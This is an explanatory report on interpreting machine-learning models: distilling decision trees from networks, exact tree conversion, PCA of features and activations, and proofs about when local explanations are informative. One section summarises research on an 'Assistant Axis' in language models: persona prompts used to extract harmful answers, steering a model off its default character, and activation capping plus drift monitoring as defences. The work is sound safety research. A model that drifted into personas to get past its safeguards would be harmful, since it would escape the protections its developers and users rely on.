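A program that steers a robot or plays a game makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it faces next. Researchers call such a program a policy. If a tree learns only from games that the network played, one wrong move can lead to a position for which it has no examples, and its errors can build up.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the standard remedy, DAGGER (short for dataset aggregation), in which the student plays and the teacher supplies the correct move for the positions that the student reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it to decision trees in a method called VIPER:

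1. Let the network play several games, and record each position with the network's move.
2. Draw a weighted sample from the records and fit a tree to it with CART.
3. Let that tree play, and record the move that the network would have made in each position the tree reached.
4. Add these records to all the earlier ones and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

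The student's own mistakes thus decide which positions the network labels next. The weights in step 2 reflect how much a mistake could cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward from position s if the network keeps playing, and Q(s, a) is the total if the player first makes move a and the network then takes over. A position whose three possible moves are worth 10, 9 and 9 has a weight of 1. A position whose moves are worth 10, 9 and 0 has a weight of 10, so it is sampled ten times as often. Bastani and colleagues found that this weighting produced trees about a tenth the size of DAGGER's for the same performance, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* shows that even smaller trees can sometimes do as well. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several players who act together.

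Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a constructed example. One student copies the network at every step but one, misses the turn to the goal, and earns nothing. Another takes a different route, differs from the network at almost every step, and earns almost the full reward. The weighting favours the second student. That makes sense if the tree will replace the network, but anyone reading the tree to learn what the network does would get nearly every step wrong.

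In one test, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in trial games. The researchers then checked the tree with automated logic software and found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle sometimes oscillated and missed. They added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the corrected tree never loses. Such a proof is far harder to obtain for a neural network, which is a strong reason to use the tree in its place. However, the proof does not cover the network. The network did not make this particular mistake, but the researchers had no way to tell whether it made others.

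### Growing a tree from a language model's answers

The teacher can also be a large language model. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, October 2026) describes a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck behind obstacles missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervising program receives a report on the robot and chooses an action, such as planning a new route, waiting or calling a human. At first the language model GPT-6 Luna makes these choices, but over time a decision tree takes over the familiar ones.

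The program builds the tree one answer at a time, not from a full batch of training data. The tree starts empty, and the program stores each new answer from the language model as a short rule that uses only the first few facts in the report, for example "not holding, moving, pedestrian ahead: wait". If the model later gives the same answer in a situation that the rule covers, the rule gains support. If it gives a different answer, the program compares the two reports, finds the first listed fact on which they differ, and splits the rule there. Once the model has confirmed a rule in two separate runs, the program can apply that rule without the model. Reports that no trusted rule covers go back to the model. Because the researchers chose the facts and their thresholds in advance, anyone can print and read the tree.

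The program also checks whether the rules helped by replaying the simulation after each run with one of the tree's or the model's interventions removed. If the robot now fails or arrives clearly later, the intervention was needed. The rule about pedestrians had looked successful, because a robot that waits for a pedestrian to pass does get moving again. In the replays, ten of the waits it triggered were unnecessary or harmful and none were needed, so the program retired the rule. But when Ceder and colleagues sent the robot through the same layout repeatedly, the tree sometimes relearned a retired rule from the language model.

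On 20 new layouts, the finished trees handled an average of 18.3 correctly without using the language model, which handled 16.3 on its own. Hand-written rules handled 18. The trees did better than the language model partly because the replays had removed some of the model's habits, so they are a poor guide to what the model would do. They also record only the model's answers, so an overseer cannot use them to find out why the model recommended waiting.

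### Rewriting the network exactly

The conversion is exact, even for untested inputs. A ReLU unit is off when its output is zero and on otherwise. Once an analyst knows which units are on, the network's remaining multiplications and additions reduce to one linear formula. The tree therefore only needs to check whether each unit is on.

In the toy lender, h1 is on if income exceeds debt, and h2 is on if debt exceeds 20,000. The two questions give four leaves:

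| Income above debt? | Debt above 20,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x1 − x2 |
| yes | yes | x1 − 3·x2 + 4 |
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 4 − 2·x2 |

The top two formulas are the perfect local surrogates for (4, 1) and (4, 3) from the start of this report. The tree also shows where each formula stops applying, which a local surrogate does not.

For larger networks, the same calculation works one layer at a time. Write the first layer's weights as a table W₀, with a row for each unit and columns for the constant, income and debt. For the toy lender, the rows are [0, 1, −1] and [−2, 0, 1]. The output weights are W₁ = [1, −2]. Let A be a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The formula in a leaf is then

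D = W₁ · A · W₀

With both units on, D = [4, 1, −3], which is the score 4 + x1 − 3·x2. With only h1 on, D = [0, 1, −1]. In a deeper network, D gives the questions for the next layer, and the analyst multiplies again. The same unit can therefore produce a different question on each branch.

The lender's final test, whether the score is above 0, acts as a third question. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, but three of these are contradictory. If income exceeds debt and debt is at most 20,000, for example, the score is income minus debt, which cannot be zero or less. Nguyen and colleagues build the whole tree in this way and then delete every rule whose conditions contradict each other. After merging the leaves that lead to refusal whenever income does not exceed debt, the toy lender becomes:

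- If income is not above debt, refuse.
- Otherwise, if debt is 20,000 or less, approve.
- Otherwise, approve only if income is above three times the debt minus 40,000.

This tree gives the right answer for all three applicants that tree A or tree B got wrong. It is also short enough for a loan officer to use, although two of its three questions compare income with debt instead of testing either one alone.

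Such mixed questions are unavoidable in general, because each unit tests a weighted sum of its inputs. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only follow a sloping boundary in steps. It would need about twenty steps to place the line "income equals debt" to within 1,000 for debts up to 20,000, and infinitely many to match it exactly. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) use mixed questions to convert networks that choose actions, such as machine controllers.

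### Why the leaves multiply

Each additional unit can double the number of leaves. Three units allow 8 on/off combinations, ten allow 1,024 and thirty allow more than a billion. If people can follow only about seven rules at once, the estimate cited earlier, even a three-unit network may produce too many.

Deleting contradictory rules helps most when there are few features. With only income and debt as features, ten units in one layer draw ten lines across a plane, dividing it into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations of active and inactive units can occur. With ten or more features, all 1,024 can occur. *Locally Constant Networks*, by Jaakkola and Lee, makes the converse point that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share the same weights. The tree is larger than the network because conversion repeats across branches the weights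 that the network stores once.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, extended the equivalence to convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, and to several other common designs. This does little to help a human reader, because the trees can be enormous. A single three-by-three filter passed over an image of 28 by 28 pixels acts as 676 units, so the tree can have up to 2^676 paths, a number with 204 digits. Aytekin also maintains that the equivalence holds for any activation function (the simple function at the end of each unit). However, if that function is a smooth curve, a finite tree can only approximate it with straight pieces, and each extra piece adds branches.

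Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, limit the tree's size with an algorithm called RENTT. It runs the training data through the network and builds branches only for the on/off combinations that occur. The tree therefore has no more leaves than there are training cases, however many units the network has. In their tests, doubling the number of hidden units multiplied RENTT's running time by less than three, while the fitted trend for the method of Nguyen and colleagues implies a factor of about half a million. They estimate that RENTT could convert a network of 10,000 hidden units in roughly half an hour or less, though it might need hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

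With this shortcut, the tree is exact only for the on/off combinations found in the data used to build it. All four applicants used to grow trees A and B have more income than debt, so h1 is always on and RENTT would build only two of the four leaves. An applicant at (2, 3) would have no branch, and the nearest available formula, x1 − 3·x2 + 4, would give a score of −3 instead of the correct −2. The decision is the same here, but in another network it might not be. RENTT can stay exact by adding branches when new combinations appear, but a tree that a bank printed for its supervisor last year might not cover this year's applicants.

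Monke and colleagues accept that the resulting trees are hard to read, since the questions mix features and the trees still have many leaves. They use the leaf formulas to calculate how much each feature contributed, which also gives them a standard for checking LIME and SHAP.

Some methods fall between imitation and conversion. Nguyen and colleagues also offer a hybrid that fits an ordinary tree to the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, then uses the network's weights to express the tree's tests in terms of the original features. The resulting trees are smaller than those from their exact method but lack that method's guarantee. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that access to a network's internals can make the search for a tree much faster than queries alone, assuming the network's internal values encode the tree's paths in a particular way.

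### One tree for a whole forest

Banks also use ensembles such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts an ensemble into the smallest single tree that makes the same decision for every possible input. The name comes from 1996 work by Breiman and Shang, who trained a tree to imitate an ensemble by fitting it to new data that the ensemble had labelled.

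An exact match with single-feature questions is possible here because the ensemble itself asks only such questions. Its thresholds cut the space of applicants into boxes, and within each box the vote never changes. To find the shallowest tree, the algorithm works out the depth Φ of the best tree for each region:

Φ(region) = 0 if every box in the region has the same result

Φ(region) = min over cuts of [1 + max(Φ(left), Φ(right))] otherwise

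The algorithm tries the possible cuts, solves the two smaller regions on either side, and stores each result for reuse. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere, so no known method for either task is fast in every case. Their algorithm still solved all six of their test problems, which used forests of ten small trees. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that general software for such hard problems has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, so exact methods may work on larger models than their worst-case behaviour suggests.

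The exact trees contain many questions that matter only for impossible cases, such as a pregnant man, because the ensemble votes on those cases too and an exact copy has to reproduce its votes. Vidal and colleagues therefore also tried removing every question that had no training cases on one side. On credit records from the scoring company FICO, this cut the tree from about 71 leaves to 16 without changing its measured accuracy. On breast-cancer records, it cut the tree from about 2,279 leaves to 36, and accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%. The pruned trees still match the ensemble on every training case, but the drop in accuracy means that the breast-cancer tree classified some new patients differently from the ensemble.

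## How principal components are used to inspect a model

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table of numbers, with one row for each case, whereas LIME and tree distillation start from a model's answers. PCA finds the directions along which the rows differ most. The calculation is the same whether the table holds applicants' features or a network's activations.

### From a table to its components

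The four applicants behind trees A and B, (2, 1), (6, 1), (4, 3) and (8, 3), are enough to show the steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's average. The average income is 5 and the average debt is 2, so the rows become (−3, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (3, 1).
2. Form the covariance matrix S. Its diagonal holds each feature's variance, the average of its squared centred values. The other entries hold the covariance, the average product of the two centred values.
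3. Find the eigenvectors of S, which are the directions a that satisfy S·a = λ·a for some number λ, called the eigenvalue.
4. Rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The one with the largest is the first principal component.

Here income has a variance of 5, debt has a variance of 1, and the covariance is 1, so

S = [5, 1; 1, 1]

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain why the method uses eigenvectors. The variance of the data along a direction a of length 1 is a′Sa, and the direction with the largest variance must satisfy the equation in step 3. The variance along that direction is λ. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

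For the four applicants, the eigenvalues are 5.24 and 0.76, and the first component is the direction (0.97, 0.23). These numbers are its loadings for income and debt, respectively. An applicant's position on the component is the sum of their centred values, each multiplied by its loading. (Statisticians call this position a score, but it is unrelated to the lender's score s.) For (4, 3), the position is 0.97·(−1) + 0.23·1 = −0.74. The total variance is 6, so the first component explains 5.24/6, or 87%, of it. Reversing the signs of both loadings gives an equally good solution, so two programs can draw mirror images of the same plot.

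Loadings are easy to read when the features have names. *Principal Component Analysis* (Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues, 2023) analyses five indicators for 149 countries. On the first component, social support, healthy life expectancy and freedom of choice have loadings between 0.50 and 0.56, perceived corruption has a loading of −0.38, and generosity has a loading near zero. Someone with no statistical training can see from this roughly what the component measures. It explains 47.0% of the variance, and the second component, which is mostly generosity, explains another 24.5%.

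The result also depends on the units. If the lender recorded debt in thousands and income in tens of thousands, debt would have a variance of 100. The first component would then be almost entirely debt, with a loading of 0.99, and would explain 96% of the variance. Analysts often prevent this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation before the analysis. Income and debt then get equal loadings of 0.71, and the first component explains 72%. All three results are correct for the same four people, so a percentage means little unless the analyst also reports the scaling. The analyst also chooses how many components to keep. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% of the variance as a common but subjective cut-off.

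### What the method guarantees

An analyst who keeps only the first q components can rebuild an approximate version of every row:

rebuilt case = average + Σ over the q components of (position · loadings)

No other summary of the same kind with q directions has a smaller total squared error than the first q principal components. Greenacre and colleagues explain this with a right-angled triangle. The squared distance from a case to the average equals the squared distance from its rebuilt version to the average, plus the squared error. The case's distance to the average is fixed, so the directions that preserve the most spread also leave the least error.

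This guarantee covers only the data, not the model's decision. When the applicant at (4, 3) is rebuilt from the first component alone, the income becomes 42,800 and the debt 18,300. The lender would give that person a score of 2.4 and approve the loan. It would also approve the other three rebuilt applicants, so the file's only refusal is lost even though the first component is the best one-number summary and keeps 87% of the variance.

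### Components as a model's inputs

Analysts apply PCA to the features before they train a model, to the activations of a trained network, and to successive batches of cases to watch for drift. Before training, PCA replaces a long list of overlapping features with a few uncorrelated ones, which can speed up training and remove some noise.

Principal component analysis can also hide what the original features were. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, used a public file of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. To protect privacy, the file gives 28 of its 30 features only as components, named V1 to V28. The fraud detector is designed for people to read, because it adds up a separate effect for each feature and for some pairs of features. Fazel and colleagues found that V17 and V12 were moderately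 associated with fraud. Without the loadings, neither a cardholder whose payment the bank has blocked nor the official who reviews the case can use the information that V17 was unusual. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) adds that components have no units and that each original feature's contribution is spread over several of them.

If the toy lender had trained its network on the two components instead of on income and debt, the network would have no input for debt alone, because another 10,000 of debt would shift the first component by 0.23 and the second by 0.97. LIME could alter the components one at a time, but one step along the first component means 9,700 more income together with 2,300 more debt, and few applicants would find a coefficient for that combination helpful. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components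 for Neural Network Initialization*, conclude that explanations based on perturbation are inherently harder to interpret for models trained on components. The difficulty depends partly on access, since an analyst can perturb income and debt directly only with the complete program, which computes the components from the raw features. An outside reviewer may receive just the network and a table of components.

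That reviewer needs the loadings, which carry a straight-line explanation back to the original features:

weight of feature j = Σ over k of (weight of component k) · (loading of feature j on component k)

Near (4, 3), the lender's score rises by 0.28 for each step along the first component and falls by 3.15 for each step along the second, whose loadings are −0.23 and 0.97. The weight of income is therefore 0.28·0.97 + (−3.15)·(−0.23), or 1, and the weight of debt is 0.28·0.23 + (−3.15)·0.97, or −3, which are the correct slopes. If the reviewer converted only the first component back to income and debt, the weights would be 0.28 and 0.07. More debt would appear to help slightly, even though the lender refused this applicant because of debt.

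*Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) uses this multiplication to explain a regression trained on eight components that kept 95% of the variance. Its formula also adds the features' averages, which is a step for rebuilding a case from its components. This distorts the weights unless the features are already centred.

SHAP values for components can't be converted back to the original features in this way, because each value already combines a weight with the applicant's distance from the average. If we treat the straight-line formula near (4, 3) as the whole model, use the four applicants as the comparison group, and fill in any absent feature from all four, SHAP gives −1 for income and −3 for debt. Applied to the components, it gives −0.2 and −3.8, and multiplying these by the loadings produces +0.7 for income and −3.7 for debt. Income has changed sign, and the total is no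 longer −4. *Latent SHAP* (2022) calls this kind of shortcut "naive" and uses PCA to test an alternative, because PCA can be undone exactly and so provides a correct answer for comparison.

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues avoid the translation by moving PCA inside the network. They use the loadings as the starting weights of the first layer, hold that layer fixed while the others train, and then train all the layers together. The network's inputs are the original features, so LIME and SHAP can be used as usual. If the first layer stays fixed throughout, the network computes the same thing as PCA followed by a separate network, but the explanation is in terms of income and debt rather than components.

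*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) fits logical rules to a network's answers as a surrogate, and describes two ways to use principal components to shorten the list of features. In the first, the analyst fits the rules to the components, then translates the components back into a few original features. In the second, the analyst fits the rules only to original features with unusually large loadings on the eight leading components. The second method gives rules about original features directly, but it selects those features by how they vary in the data, which may have little to do with how much they affect the network's answers.

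Explaining a model along components can be useful even when the original features are available. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (2021) argues that plots of one feature at a time can mislead when features are strongly correlated, because each plot shows only a tiny part of their combined effect. If debt nearly always rises with income among a bank's customers, a supervisor may learn more from the combined effect of the two, but an applicant considering paying off a loan still needs to know the effect of debt alone.

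### What the activations of the toy lender look like

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers apply principal component analysis (PCA) to activations. They run many inputs through a network, record the activations, and find the directions in which the activations vary most. They hope that the structure they find matches the structure of the network's computation.

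In the toy lender, the record has two columns:

| Applicant (income, debt) | h1 | h2 | Position on first component | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | −2 | approves |
| (6, 1) | 5 | 0 | +2 | approves |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 1 | −2 | refuses |
| (8, 3) | 5 | 1 | +2 | approves |

The variance of h1 is 4, the variance of h2 is 0.25, and their covariance is zero. The first component is therefore h1, which accounts for 4/4.25, or 94%, of the variance. On a plot of this component, (2, 1) and (4, 3) fall on the same point, although the lender approves one and refuses the other. Only h2 separates them, and a cut-off of 70% or even 90% would discard it. If the analyst sets h2 to its average of 0.5 for everyone and runs the rest of the network, the scores become 0, 4, 0 and 4, and the lender refuses both.

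The 94% also partly reflects the arbitrary scale of each unit's values. Suppose an engineer multiplies h2 by 10 and cuts its weight in the final sum from 2 to 0.2. Every possible applicant still gets the same score, but the variance of h2 is now 25, so the first component becomes the debt unit, with 86% of the variance. In a large network, a few unusually large activations can dominate the first component in much the same way.

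Some researchers nevertheless treat high variance explained as a sign that a network is interpretable. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers partly by how much variance the top two components explain and how many components it takes to reach 90%. The toy lender would do very well on both figures, but they measure how concentrated the activations are, not whether anybody can say what the leading directions mean.

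PCA also cannot find more directions than there are activations. The toy lender has two activations, so it has at most two components. Large networks may represent many more concepts than they have activations by using overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. This idea, called the superposition hypothesis, is a key reason why Sharkey and colleagues no longer count PCA among the predominant methods for taking language models apart. Researchers have mostly turned to sparse dictionary learning, which can look for more directions than there are activations. PCA is still useful for mapping how a network's activations differ across a set of cases that researchers choose.

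### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents such a map for the characters a chatbot can play. It covers three language models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. None was among the most advanced models even when the paper came out.

With a language model's help, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. They asked the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over the fully played answers, and separately over the partly played ones, as long as there were at least ten. Each average is a role vector. They then ran PCA on each model's role vectors.

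| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of their variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The 70% refers to differences between averages, each taken over hundreds of answers. Averaging cancels out much of what makes one answer different from another, such as its topic and wording. In 18,777 individual replies from ordinary chats, the components of this "persona space" covered only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations.

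The directions found by PCA have no labels. The loadings did not help to interpret them, because they are weights on activations, which are also unlabelled, unlike the indicators in the example of the 149 countries. Lu and colleagues instead looked at which roles fell at each end of a component and judged what those roles had in common. One end of the first component had characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan, and the other had the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The roles were arranged similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The chatbot's default character, the helpful Assistant, lay only 3% of the way in from the consultant's end of the first component, but nearer the middle on the other leading components. The researchers concluded that the first component roughly measures similarity to the Assistant.

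Later components were harder to name. For the third, the researchers suggested "solitary to relational" in Gemma, "empathetic to blunt" in Qwen and "passionate to robotic" in Llama, and marked each label with a question mark.

Lu and colleagues used a slightly different direction from the first component in their main experiments. They subtracted the average activations of the fully played roles from the Assistant's average activations and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity to the first component, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, is above 0.71 in the middle layer. That is high for a space with so many dimensions, but it allows an angle of almost 45 degrees. They recommend the subtraction because the first component may represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the first component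 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Assistant Axis* no longer describes the axis as the first component.

A plot can't establish that a direction affects behaviour, so the researchers added a multiple of the axis to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply across 1,100 prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers. Steering along the first component had similar effects.

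A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes the activations h only if they fall too far from the Assistant's end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2 and the position is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 steps along v to bring the position up to 2. If the position is 3, nothing changes. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary for general readers. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that did best on these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller. Capping along the first component instead of the axis was less effective.

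These experiments are much stronger evidence than the variance percentages because they show how changing the activations affects what the model does. However, they support the interpretation of only one direction in each model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their readings of the other components rest mainly on inspection and would need similar experiments.

Anthropic's summary includes the plot for Llama, which has a dot for each role, coloured by similarity to the Assistant. It shows a non-specialist that the model's activations are similar when it plays a consultant and when it plays the Assistant, and quite different when it plays a ghost. But the reader has to rely on the researchers for the name of the axis, and the plot doesn't show how much of the model's activity it leaves out. Two roles that are close together on the plot may also be far apart on a component it doesn't show,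 like the two applicants who share a dot.

### Watching for drift

To watch for changes over time, an analyst keeps the components from an earlier batch and uses them to reconstruct new cases. A case with a large reconstruction error is unlike the earlier ones. Suppose the toy lender receives an applicant at (2, 3), with an income of 20,000 and a debt of 30,000. This is the applicant for whom RENTT's tree had no branch. Both values appear in the original file, but never together. Reconstructing this applicant from the first component of the inputs gives a squared error of 2.8, nearly twice the largest among the original four applicants.

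An official would then want to know which feature caused the alarm. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) divides the error among the features with Shapley values, the rule behind SHAP. Because the features are usually correlated when people use PCA this way, the method accounts for what the known features imply about the absent ones. In Takeishi's numerical examples, this explained anomalies better than the raw error of each feature. However, the alarm shows only that the case is unusual. The lender's decision on it may be sound, and a bad decision on an ordinary applicant would not trigger the alarm.

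Lu and colleagues tracked a model's position on the Assistant Axis from one reply to the next to detect drift within a conversation. Other language models played the users. When the model helped with coding, its position stayed near the Assistant's end. It moved away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted the position fairly well, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77.

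Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of language models, offer a public demonstration in which anyone can chat with a model and watch its position change. Users can easily see the line fall, but it is harder to tell what the fall means. In a separate test on Qwen, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with more harmful answers to the next question. The model gave harmful answers more often as a demon than as an angel, though the two roles lay about equally far from the Assistant.

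## What can be proved about explanations and approximations

The main guarantee for principal components covers the data but not the model's decisions. For local explanations and decision trees, theorists have proved results about those decisions. Many of these results are negative, but their conditions show what a bank would have to add to an explanation to make it reliable.

### What an explanation rules out

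In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026, Günther, Szabados and colleagues start from what the recipient already knows. The recipient knows that the model f belongs to some family F, such as straight-line formulas or decision trees of any size. The model's output for one case, x₀, narrows the family, and an explanation may narrow it further:

F_predict = every g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

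F_explain = every g in F_predict that also has the same explanation at x₀

The explanation is informative if this second narrowing restricts how the model could treat other cases. The precise definition uses a random sample of cases and the list of outputs that each function gives on them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that F_predict allows a list that F_explain does not, and uninformative otherwise.

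This is a different requirement from fidelity. An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful and uninformative.

Suppose an official learns that the applicant at (4, 3) scored −1, and that the score there rises by 1 for each 10,000 of income and falls by 3 for each 10,000 of debt. (These slopes together are the gradient.) As explained earlier, these slopes apply to every applicant if the lender uses one straight-line formula for everybody. If the official knows only that the score is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere and no corners or jumps, the gradient rules out nothing about the other applicants on file. The proof is a patch:

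1. Take any differentiable function g that gives −1 at (4, 3), with whatever scores you like for the other applicants.
2. Draw a circle around (4, 3) that contains none of them.
3. Within half that radius, replace g with a function that has the reported slopes, and join the two smoothly before the edge of the circle.

The patched function has the right explanation, and everyone else keeps their score from g. The toy lender's score has corners, but the same patch works if straight pieces replace the smooth join.

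Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on its slopes | slopes and curvature both have known limits |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
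| Some case with the opposite decision | a tree of any depth, or continuous, or differentiable | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the score has a known maximum rate of change and the bank reports the score of that case |

Although SHAP compares the applicant with other people, the SHAP values at (4, 3) depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of real or made-up applicants with an income of exactly 40,000 or a debt of exactly 30,000. If incomes and debts vary continuously, nobody else on file matches either figure exactly. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of these other people, give that box any score, and adjust another box elsewhere to restore the average, which leaves the SHAP values unchanged.

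Real files contain rounded figures and categories such as marital status, so applicants do share values and this proof does not apply directly. When a model is constant on each cell of a fixed grid and applicants fill the whole grid, SHAP is informative. If income and debt rise together so closely that all applicants lie along the grid's diagonal, SHAP can become uninformative again, because it depends on combinations of income and debt that no applicant has.

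The standard is also strict, because it counts only what a recipient can exclude with certainty. Many officials would be content with 95% odds, but an anchor with 95% precision is uninformative about deep trees because everyone on file who meets the rule could belong to the other 5%. Any finite number of gradients, SHAP values or non-overlapping anchors remains uninformative for the same families. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future work. They accept that a fallible hint can help a developer look for bugs, but their concern is with applicants and officials who expect to rely on the explanation.

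### Limits that make an explanation usable

Limiting the slopes is not enough, because a slope can still reverse within a very short distance. A limit on curvature, β, restricts how fast the slopes can change, and the proof of the positive result uses the inequality

|f(y) − f(x₀) − slopes·(y − x₀)| ≤ (β/2) · distance²

Suppose a lender uses a smooth score and guarantees that β is 2. It refuses an applicant whose score is −1 and whose slope for debt, measured in tens of thousands, is −3. If the applicant repays t, the new score must lie between −1 + 3t − t² and −1 + 3t + t². Repaying 3,820 is therefore certain to be enough, and repaying less than 3,000 is certain not to be. Without the guarantee, the slope gives only an estimate of a little over 3,300, with no bound on its error.

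The toy lender's slopes jump when debt passes 20,000, so no single β applies to the whole model, but the bank could report how far the explanation holds. The nearest corner to (4, 3) is the line where income equals debt, about 7,000 away in straight-line distance across income and debt. The slopes of +1 and −3 are exact within that radius, so repaying a little over 3,300 will reverse the decision. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation locally stable. They prove that a gradient with a stated radius and a limit on its variation is informative, even if the recipient otherwise knows only that the slopes are continuous and bounded. LIME's width cannot replace this radius because it does not show how far the fitted slopes hold.

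Similar additions help with reversals. "The lender would have approved you with a debt of 20,000" is true of the applicant at (4, 3), but the applicant cannot infer from this alone whether the lender would also approve a debt of 19,000. The score at (4, 2) is 2, and the toy lender's score never changes by more than about 3.16 per 10,000 of distance. If the bank reported both that score and that limit, the applicant could work out that the lender approves everyone within about 6,300 of (4, 2).

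If a reversal is guaranteed to be the nearest one, every closer case must get the original decision, even when the model is very complicated. For the applicant at (4, 3), the nearest reversal is an income just above 41,000 with a debt just below 27,000, so the lender refuses everyone closer to this applicant than about 3,160. In practice, programs usually search for a close reversal without proving that it is the nearest, so some closer cases may also get a different decision.

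A depth limit helps SHAP and anchors because a tree with at most K questions on any path has at most 2^K leaves. Once the people in a sample occupy all the available leaves, the tree's average and an anchor's precision are fixed. But the theorem proves only that the explanation rules something out. An official can't use it to work out what, whereas limits on slope, curvature or radius lead to figures that an applicant can use.

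### How far this reaches LIME

The negative result for gradients covers anything that can be calculated from the gradient alone. It doesn't cover LIME, which queries the model at a distance from the case and approaches the gradient only as the kernel width shrinks. *What does LIME really see in images?* shows that LIME's coefficients for smooth models resemble sums of integrated gradients, which average the slopes along a path from a baseline picture to the original instead of taking the slope at one point.

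This difference sometimes favours LIME. Günther and colleagues prove that adding even arbitrarily small wiggles to a straight-line formula makes its gradients uninformative, because the slope at any one point can then be almost anything. A LIME fit over a neighbourhood much wider than the wiggles would mostly average them out and recover the line.

For differentiable models in general, though, a short argument leads to the same negative conclusion for LIME as for gradients. LIME uses only the model's outputs on the copies, perhaps 5,000 of them. Whatever scores we choose for the other people on file, some smooth function gives them those scores and also agrees with the lender's model on (4, 3) and all the copies, provided that no copy coincides with a person on file. LIME would explain that function in the same way as the lender's model. Günther and colleagues state no theorem for LIME, but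 their reasoning extends to it this far.

*Explaining the Explainer* takes the opposite approach and calculates what LIME returns for a model simple enough to analyse. The model is a straight-line formula with slope a_j for feature j. LIME uses bins here, as in its standard software, and the copies follow a bell-shaped distribution. As the number of copies grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches

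−a_j · θ_j / [α_j · (1 − α_j)]

where α_j is the weighted share of copies that fall in the applicant's bin, and θ_j depends on the edges of the bin and the width. With some algebra, this becomes

coefficient = slope × (average value inside the applicant's bin − average value outside it)

with both averages weighted by closeness to the applicant.

The formula implies that if the model ignores a feature, the slope is zero and the coefficient approaches zero. Results also vary less between runs as the number of copies grows, because using four times as many roughly halves the random error.

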